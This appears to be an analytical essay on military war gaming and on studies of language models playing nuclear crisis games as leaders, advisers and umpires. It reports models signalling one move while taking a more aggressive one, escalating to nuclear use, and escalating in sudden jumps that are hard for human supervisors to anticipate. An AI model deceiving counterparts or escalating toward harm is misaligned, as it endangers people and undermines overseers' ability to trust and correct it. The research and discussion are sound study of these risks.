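War game designers still face pressure to produce welcome results. Officials told GAO that some of the military's own designers may avoid embarrassing their sponsors, and that contractors may try to please sponsors to win more work. At one regional command, officials suspected that an aerospace company was using a game to promote equipment it sold.

Demand for games also exceeded supply. The Naval War College could meet only about 40% of requests for its games, and eight of the eleven combatant commands, which direct American forces in a region or a specialty such as space, said they lacked the resources they needed. GAO found that organisations across the department broadly agreed on what makes a good game, and it identified 13 principles of design, play and analysis shared by their guides.

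The biggest obstacle to learning was poor record-keeping. In 2015 the department had created a central store of information about games, but most sponsors did not have to contribute to it. Some officials thought nobody was maintaining it any more, and others had never heard of it. Several organisations kept their own records in systems that were not properly linked.

The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. On its follow-up page, GAO lists three as complete and seven as open, with most of the status updates dated December 2025. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have set standards for educating the people who run their games, and the Navy now offers a two-week introductory course. The recommendations on sharing data and planning a common calendar are still open.

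Better records would give planners something like the pooled results that hospitals use. If Blue ran out of the same missile in 30 games by different designers, planners would have good reason to look at the stockpile, though they would also need to check whether all 30 games had used the same table. They could compare parts of a game with evidence available before a war, such as repair times or how often a missile hits in tests.

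### Running one war thousands of times

A large game can take months to organise, so people can play only a few versions of it. AI-assisted games, such as those from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, can run a scenario thousands of times. Repetition is valuable because luck may decide a single game. If one lucky hit sinks a carrier, the players may learn a lesson that would not hold the next time.

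Repeated war gaming is not entirely new. Anderson cites a newspaper report that Schwarzkopf ran hundreds of computer games between August 1990 and January 1991. One scenario produced 45,000 simulated American casualties, and another run produced 30,000 in the first twenty days. More runs would not have corrected a false assumption about how well the Iraqi army would fight.

A small invented example shows why. Blue sends ten supply ships to an island and wins if at least seven arrive. The designers assume that each ship has an 80% chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k ships arrive is

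C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k ships from ten. Adding the results for seven, eight, nine and ten ships gives Blue an 88% chance of winning. But suppose the enemy's missiles are better than the designers think, and each ship really has only a 60% chance. The same calculation then gives Blue a 38% chance.

| Number of runs | Range in which the simulated win rate will usually fall | Blue's real chance of winning |
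|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% to 94% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 86% to 90% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 87% to 89% | 38% |

The ranges cover about 95% of cases. With a hundred times as many runs, the range is about ten times narrower but still centered on the wrong number. A planner who sees "88%, plus or minus 1" may reasonably trust that estimate more than the result of a single game, although the assumption behind the estimate is no better.

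The runs would be more useful if the designers varied each ship's assumed chance of getting through. Blue's chance of winning is 17% if that chance is 50%, 65% if it is 70%, and 99% if it is 90%. The planner would then know that the decision depends heavily on one uncertain number, and could spend money on measuring it, perhaps by testing a ship's defences against better missiles. Davis and Blumenthal recommended using models this way, to explore uncertainty rather than produce answers.

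AI could also help by playing Red and searching for attacks like Van Riper's, which a human team might take years to think of. Language models may or may not make good players, but either way the simulation would determine which of their attacks succeeded. If the designers had left out sea mines, Red could play 10,000 times without ever blocking the island's harbour.

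## Language models in nuclear crisis games

A language model writes text using patterns learned from huge amounts of existing text, so it can play a president or a general in a war game. It is available at any hour and costs far less than a room full of officials. A team preparing for a nuclear crisis could use one as an opponent, an adviser or a scenario writer. The usefulness of this practice would depend on how models behave in such games, which several research groups have tested since 2024.

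### Payne's tournament

The most detailed test is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Newer versions have since replaced all three models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army.

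Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a race for rare minerals, a challenge from a rising power, a feared first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, Payne told the models that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win.

Each turn had three steps.

1. The model assessed the crisis, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
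2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced what it would do (the signal) and then chose what it would really do (the action).

The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each learned only afterwards what the other had announced and done.

The models chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. The more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that raised it one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

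Payne measured bluffing by comparing each model's signals with its actions. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude's minor actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once a crisis reached nuclear threats, it usually went further than it had announced.

### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

Payne reports tactical nuclear use (limited strikes on military targets) in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The table shows how often each model reached each of three escalation levels in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

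| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to attack cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These figures overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Two of the steps above tactical use are only threats, so a model that threatened the enemy's cities without firing anything still counts in the first row. The table also includes accidents. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lesser step and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

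GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Payne interprets this as an effect of time pressure but acknowledges that the scenarios also differed. In the first-strike scenario, for example, the instructions warned that failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

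None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest action they took was returning to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all actions. Payne calls the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming. But the less aggressive side lost territory each turn, and several scenarios warned that backing down would look weak, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede. The result may show that the models understood the game.

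### The earlier finding

Two years earlier, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had found nuclear use to be much rarer. In its simulations, one model played all eight countries for 14 days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that included disarmament, trade deals, invasion and nuclear attack. The researchers ran five models ten times each in three scenarios, one of which began with no conflict.

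In that neutral scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. A GPT-3.5 simulation contained nearly 600 actions, so it averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks. The 0.2% figure is a share of actions, while Payne's is a share of games, so the gap between the two studies looks larger than it is.

A fifth model, GPT-4-Base, lacked the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. It generated the text "We have it! Let's use it" as the justification for one of them.

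All five models built up their armed forces, even in the neutral scenario. Their aggression also rose in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict, which would make it hard for a human supervisor to know when to step in.

### Where models and human experts differ

Neither study had human players, so neither can show whether people would have behaved differently in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended how to respond to a swarm of Chinese militia boats around an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned what to do after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

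The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six playing the same game, including the discussion between team members. They compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With only 48 human teams, the comparison probably missed some real differences, so these counts may overstate how closely the models matched the experts.

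All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more, but only for automatic targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely than the experts to increase weapons production at home. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reserves or start a draft, GPT-4 to choose domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o to choose secret operations. The models were therefore not simply more warlike than the experts.

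The discussions were less lifelike than the decisions. Simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing all members of a team as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the team's choices.

Payne gave one leader a cautious character and the other an unpredictable one, but each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. He offers this as evidence that Cold War stereotypes did not drive the results. It is a drawback for trainers, because a crew that asks for a cautious opponent may get one that plays in the model's usual style.

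### Why do models escalate?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and far fewer works explain how to end a limited nuclear war or tolerate a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training texts. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and called for experiments to test it.

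In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the escalation comes from the game instead. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and changed the set-up twice.

| Set-up | What happened |
|---|---|
| Players set their own aims | Nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
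| Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that this can't settle the question. If "a few" meant three, then even if nuclear weapons were used in all three games of one version and none of another, a split that complete would arise by chance in one of ten experiments. Their players also described their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so either difference could explain why the first two versions stayed calm.

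Rivera and colleagues had already run a version of this test. When they removed the countries' goals from the instructions, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not change significantly, but they had taken so few such actions with the goals included that the number could hardly fall. The GPT-3.5 result gives League and Dawson some support, at least for one old model.

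The game can't be the whole explanation. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while a game between two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed calm for all 40. The rules were identical, so the difference must come largely from the models.

Later training probably accounts for some of that difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base come from the same family, but only GPT-4-Base, which lacks that training, launched nuclear attacks. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4-Base also follows instructions poorly and received shorter ones. Payne suspects that similar training explains GPT-5.2's restraint, and that the model can lose this restraint as defeat approaches.

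There is decent evidence so far that both the goal and the model matter. The idea about strategy books is plausible, but nobody in this dispute has tested it directly.

### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and independently varying whether the player has a set goal and whether it picks its moves from a list or describes its own. They estimate this would take a few hundred games. They would repeat the work with other models later.

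Including several models from the start would show whether a goal affects them all alike. Three models, each tested with and without a goal and with and without a list, make 12 combinations, or 360 games at 30 games per combination. Half the games would have a set goal, giving the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 50% to 65%. Each model would play only 60 games with a goal and 60 without, enough to detect a rise from 50% to about 74%.

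Even this design would leave out two possible causes, the scoring and the training text. A model may escalate simply because the rules reward it with territory. Switching between models is a poor test of the training text's influence, since developers probably use many of the same books and articles. The table lists a more direct test for each explanation.

| Suspected cause | Change that should reduce nuclear use |
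|---|---|
| Strategy texts | Train a copy of the model on more writing about restraint |
| Later training | Use a model that had different later training |
| Goals | Remove the order to win |
| List of actions | Let the model describe its own moves |
| Scoring | Stop giving territory to the more aggressive side |

The answer would matter to trainers because they can fix the escalation by rewriting the exercise if goals or scoring cause most of it. Rewriting won't be enough if the cause lies in the model.

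Scoring may also explain why other AI games end differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes model runs in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. In Payne's games, a side won outright if its lead grew big enough, and most games ended that way.

### Learning the model's habits

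A team that practises against a model will get better at beating that model. This is useful only where the model resembles the real opponent. For nuclear crises, there is almost nothing to compare the model with, and there is no equivalent of the covert tests used at airports.

One game in Payne's tournament, played between two models with a deadline, is an example of the danger. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. Near the end, Gemini noted this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war. Gemini's description of the pattern was accurate, but the pattern came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

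People could pick up false lessons in the same way. When one of Payne's models reached the tactical nuclear level, its opponent backed down less than one time in five. Officers who trained in that game would learn that nuclear threats seldom work. That might be true of real leaders, or it might only reflect the fact that players in this game lost territory when they retreated.

A model's behaviour can depend on which country it plays. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether they would destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but struck the United States in none of 12 when playing China, although the wording was otherwise the same. An American team training against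 this model as China would have faced an opponent that never struck in this scenario.

Claude Opus 5.5, a sister model, varied less in how it treated different enemy nationalities. A trainer therefore can't assume that a check on one model covers another, and would need to repeat the check whenever the software changes.

Playing more games against the same model won't reveal the problem, just as more runs of a combat model won't correct a false assumption. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play, with human players and with historical crises. Comparison with optimal play works only for games simple enough to solve. Historical crises are a difficult test because a model may repeat what happened instead of responding to the situation. This seemed to happen in their Napoleonic games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier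 in the game.

Trainers could reduce the risk that a team learns only the habits of particular models by rotating several models and holding back one opponent, preferably a person, for a final test. A team that did well against the familiar models and badly against the new opponent would probably have learned the models' habits. But doing well against all of them would still not prove much about how the team would perform in a real crisis, because the models' training data may include the same books the people learned from.

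### Can a model be as odd as a person?

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace people in matrix games, in which players argue for what should happen next and a facilitator decides. Human players hold grudges against the facilitator and prefer some players to others. They forget things, and even the best informed know far less than a model does. Cohen thinks these flaws make a game more like a real conflict, where equally flawed people make the decisions.

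The experiment with pacifists and sociopaths supports this objection, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. If such extreme descriptions changed nothing, describing a mild grudge was unlikely to have an effect. The objection is weaker for forgetfulness, because a designer can control what a model sees. Payne showed his models only the last five turns of the opponent's behaviour, plus a slowly fading record of major betrayals. This makes a model forget, but Payne had to invent the way it forgets. Cohen points out that nobody is sure what real players forget or how much.

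Human games have serious weaknesses of their own, as League and Dawson had argued a month earlier. They are expensive, so organisers can run only a few, and the result may depend on who attended. Players also tend to act more than real leaders would, because they have come to play and find inaction dull. A model's instructions are easier to control, and it can play hundreds of games in hours. League and Dawson think it is fairer to judge models against human players than against perfection.

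Both sides may be right about different kinds of practice. A team can use an opponent with no personality to learn who has to call whom, and in what order. To learn to judge whether a frightened rival is bluffing, the team needs an opponent that behaves like a frightened person, and no experiment has shown that a model can reliably behave that way.

### Models as advisers

In real governments, models are more likely to advise officials than to replace them. Rivera and colleagues warn that hurried officials may come to follow this advice with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. Earlier experiments on automation bias make this a reasonable fear.

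Small changes in a model's instructions can also change its advice. Lamparth and colleagues tested a briefing that included the president's priorities: to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. With these priorities, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing on the Chinese boats. The only change in GPT-4's advice was that it became less likely to recommend holding fire. Staff who thought they were passing on a call for caution could have received more aggressive advice.

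The advice also became more aggressive the longer the simulated advisers talked. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, but GPT-4o became more aggressive than the humans. A longer answer from a model is therefore not necessarily more careful.

Human-machine teams would practise best in games where people and AI decide together, but there are few such games to learn from. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, used crisis games to study how people with at least ten years of national security experience make decisions as AI spreads through governments. *Play to prevent* (2025), from the European Leadership Network, argues for experimental games about AI decision support in nuclear crises. It cites Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear war and contributed to a change in US policy.

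In the game set near Taiwan, Lamparth and colleagues randomly told teams of human experts that the AI weapon had high or low accuracy, and that its crew had good or poor training. Neither fact had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. This hints that the experts' reliance on the weapon was not calibrated, since calibrated reliance would require using an inaccurate weapon more cautiously. However, with only 48 teams, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

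A better test of a model as an adviser would randomly assign teams to play with no model, with a sound one, or with one that makes a serious mistake at a planned moment. Some mistakes should exaggerate the danger and others miss it. Observers could record whether anyone on the team noticed the mistake and whether the rest listened to that person. No published nuclear crisis game appears to have done this.

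### Models as scenario writers

Panda and Reddie think models are most useful for supporting games in which people still make the decisions. A model could draft the scenario, check the plot for contradictions before the game starts, write the news and intelligence reports that arrive during play, and prepare answers to players' likely questions. During play, it could help a team think through the enemy's replies, or help the organisers judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards, it could search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons did not match their decisions.

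Skilled people take a long time to write training scenarios, and, as Hawley and colleagues warned about Patriot training, each scenario soon stops being useful to a group that repeats it. A language model would solve this problem, because it could produce fifty versions of a crisis in an afternoon, varying the faults, the timing and how much information is missing. The Dutch experiment with pilots suggests that such variety helps when the problems are of a familiar kind.

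Fifty scenarios from one model may be less varied than they look, because they may share the same assumptions. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) includes a "failure of strategic imagination" among five dangers of using language models in open-ended war games. Another is escalation through adjudication, in which the umpire makes a crisis worse. When a model decides both what each side attempts and what happens, its wording becomes fact in the simulation. If it describes a naval patrol as a provocation, everyone who reads the description will respond to the patrol as one.

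Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the most aggressive of their four fully trained models, as the umpire. It wrote the daily summary of consequences for every simulation. They did not expect the choice of model to matter much, but they didn't compare it with another umpire.

Matlin argues that games that rely on language models should not inform planning, policy or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented argument that outsiders can check. This is sensible when a game will influence a war plan, but for a training exercise it may be enough to have an experienced officer review each scenario and a person decide the results of important moves.

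No study seems to have measured whether scenarios written by AI train people as well as those written by experts. A study could train half the teams on AI-written scenarios and half on expert-written ones, then test all of them on a problem written by someone who had seen neither set.

### What the armed forces are trying

Military interest is growing anyway. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed the US Naval War College's first conference on AI in war gaming, a Marine Corps tournament between humans and AI, and the use of AI in games that evaluate officers.

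Such a tournament would measure who plays better under its rules, but not whether playing against AI makes an officer better at facing a human enemy. To test that, the Marine Corps could have some officers train against AI and others against people for the same number of hours, then have both groups play human opponents they had never met.
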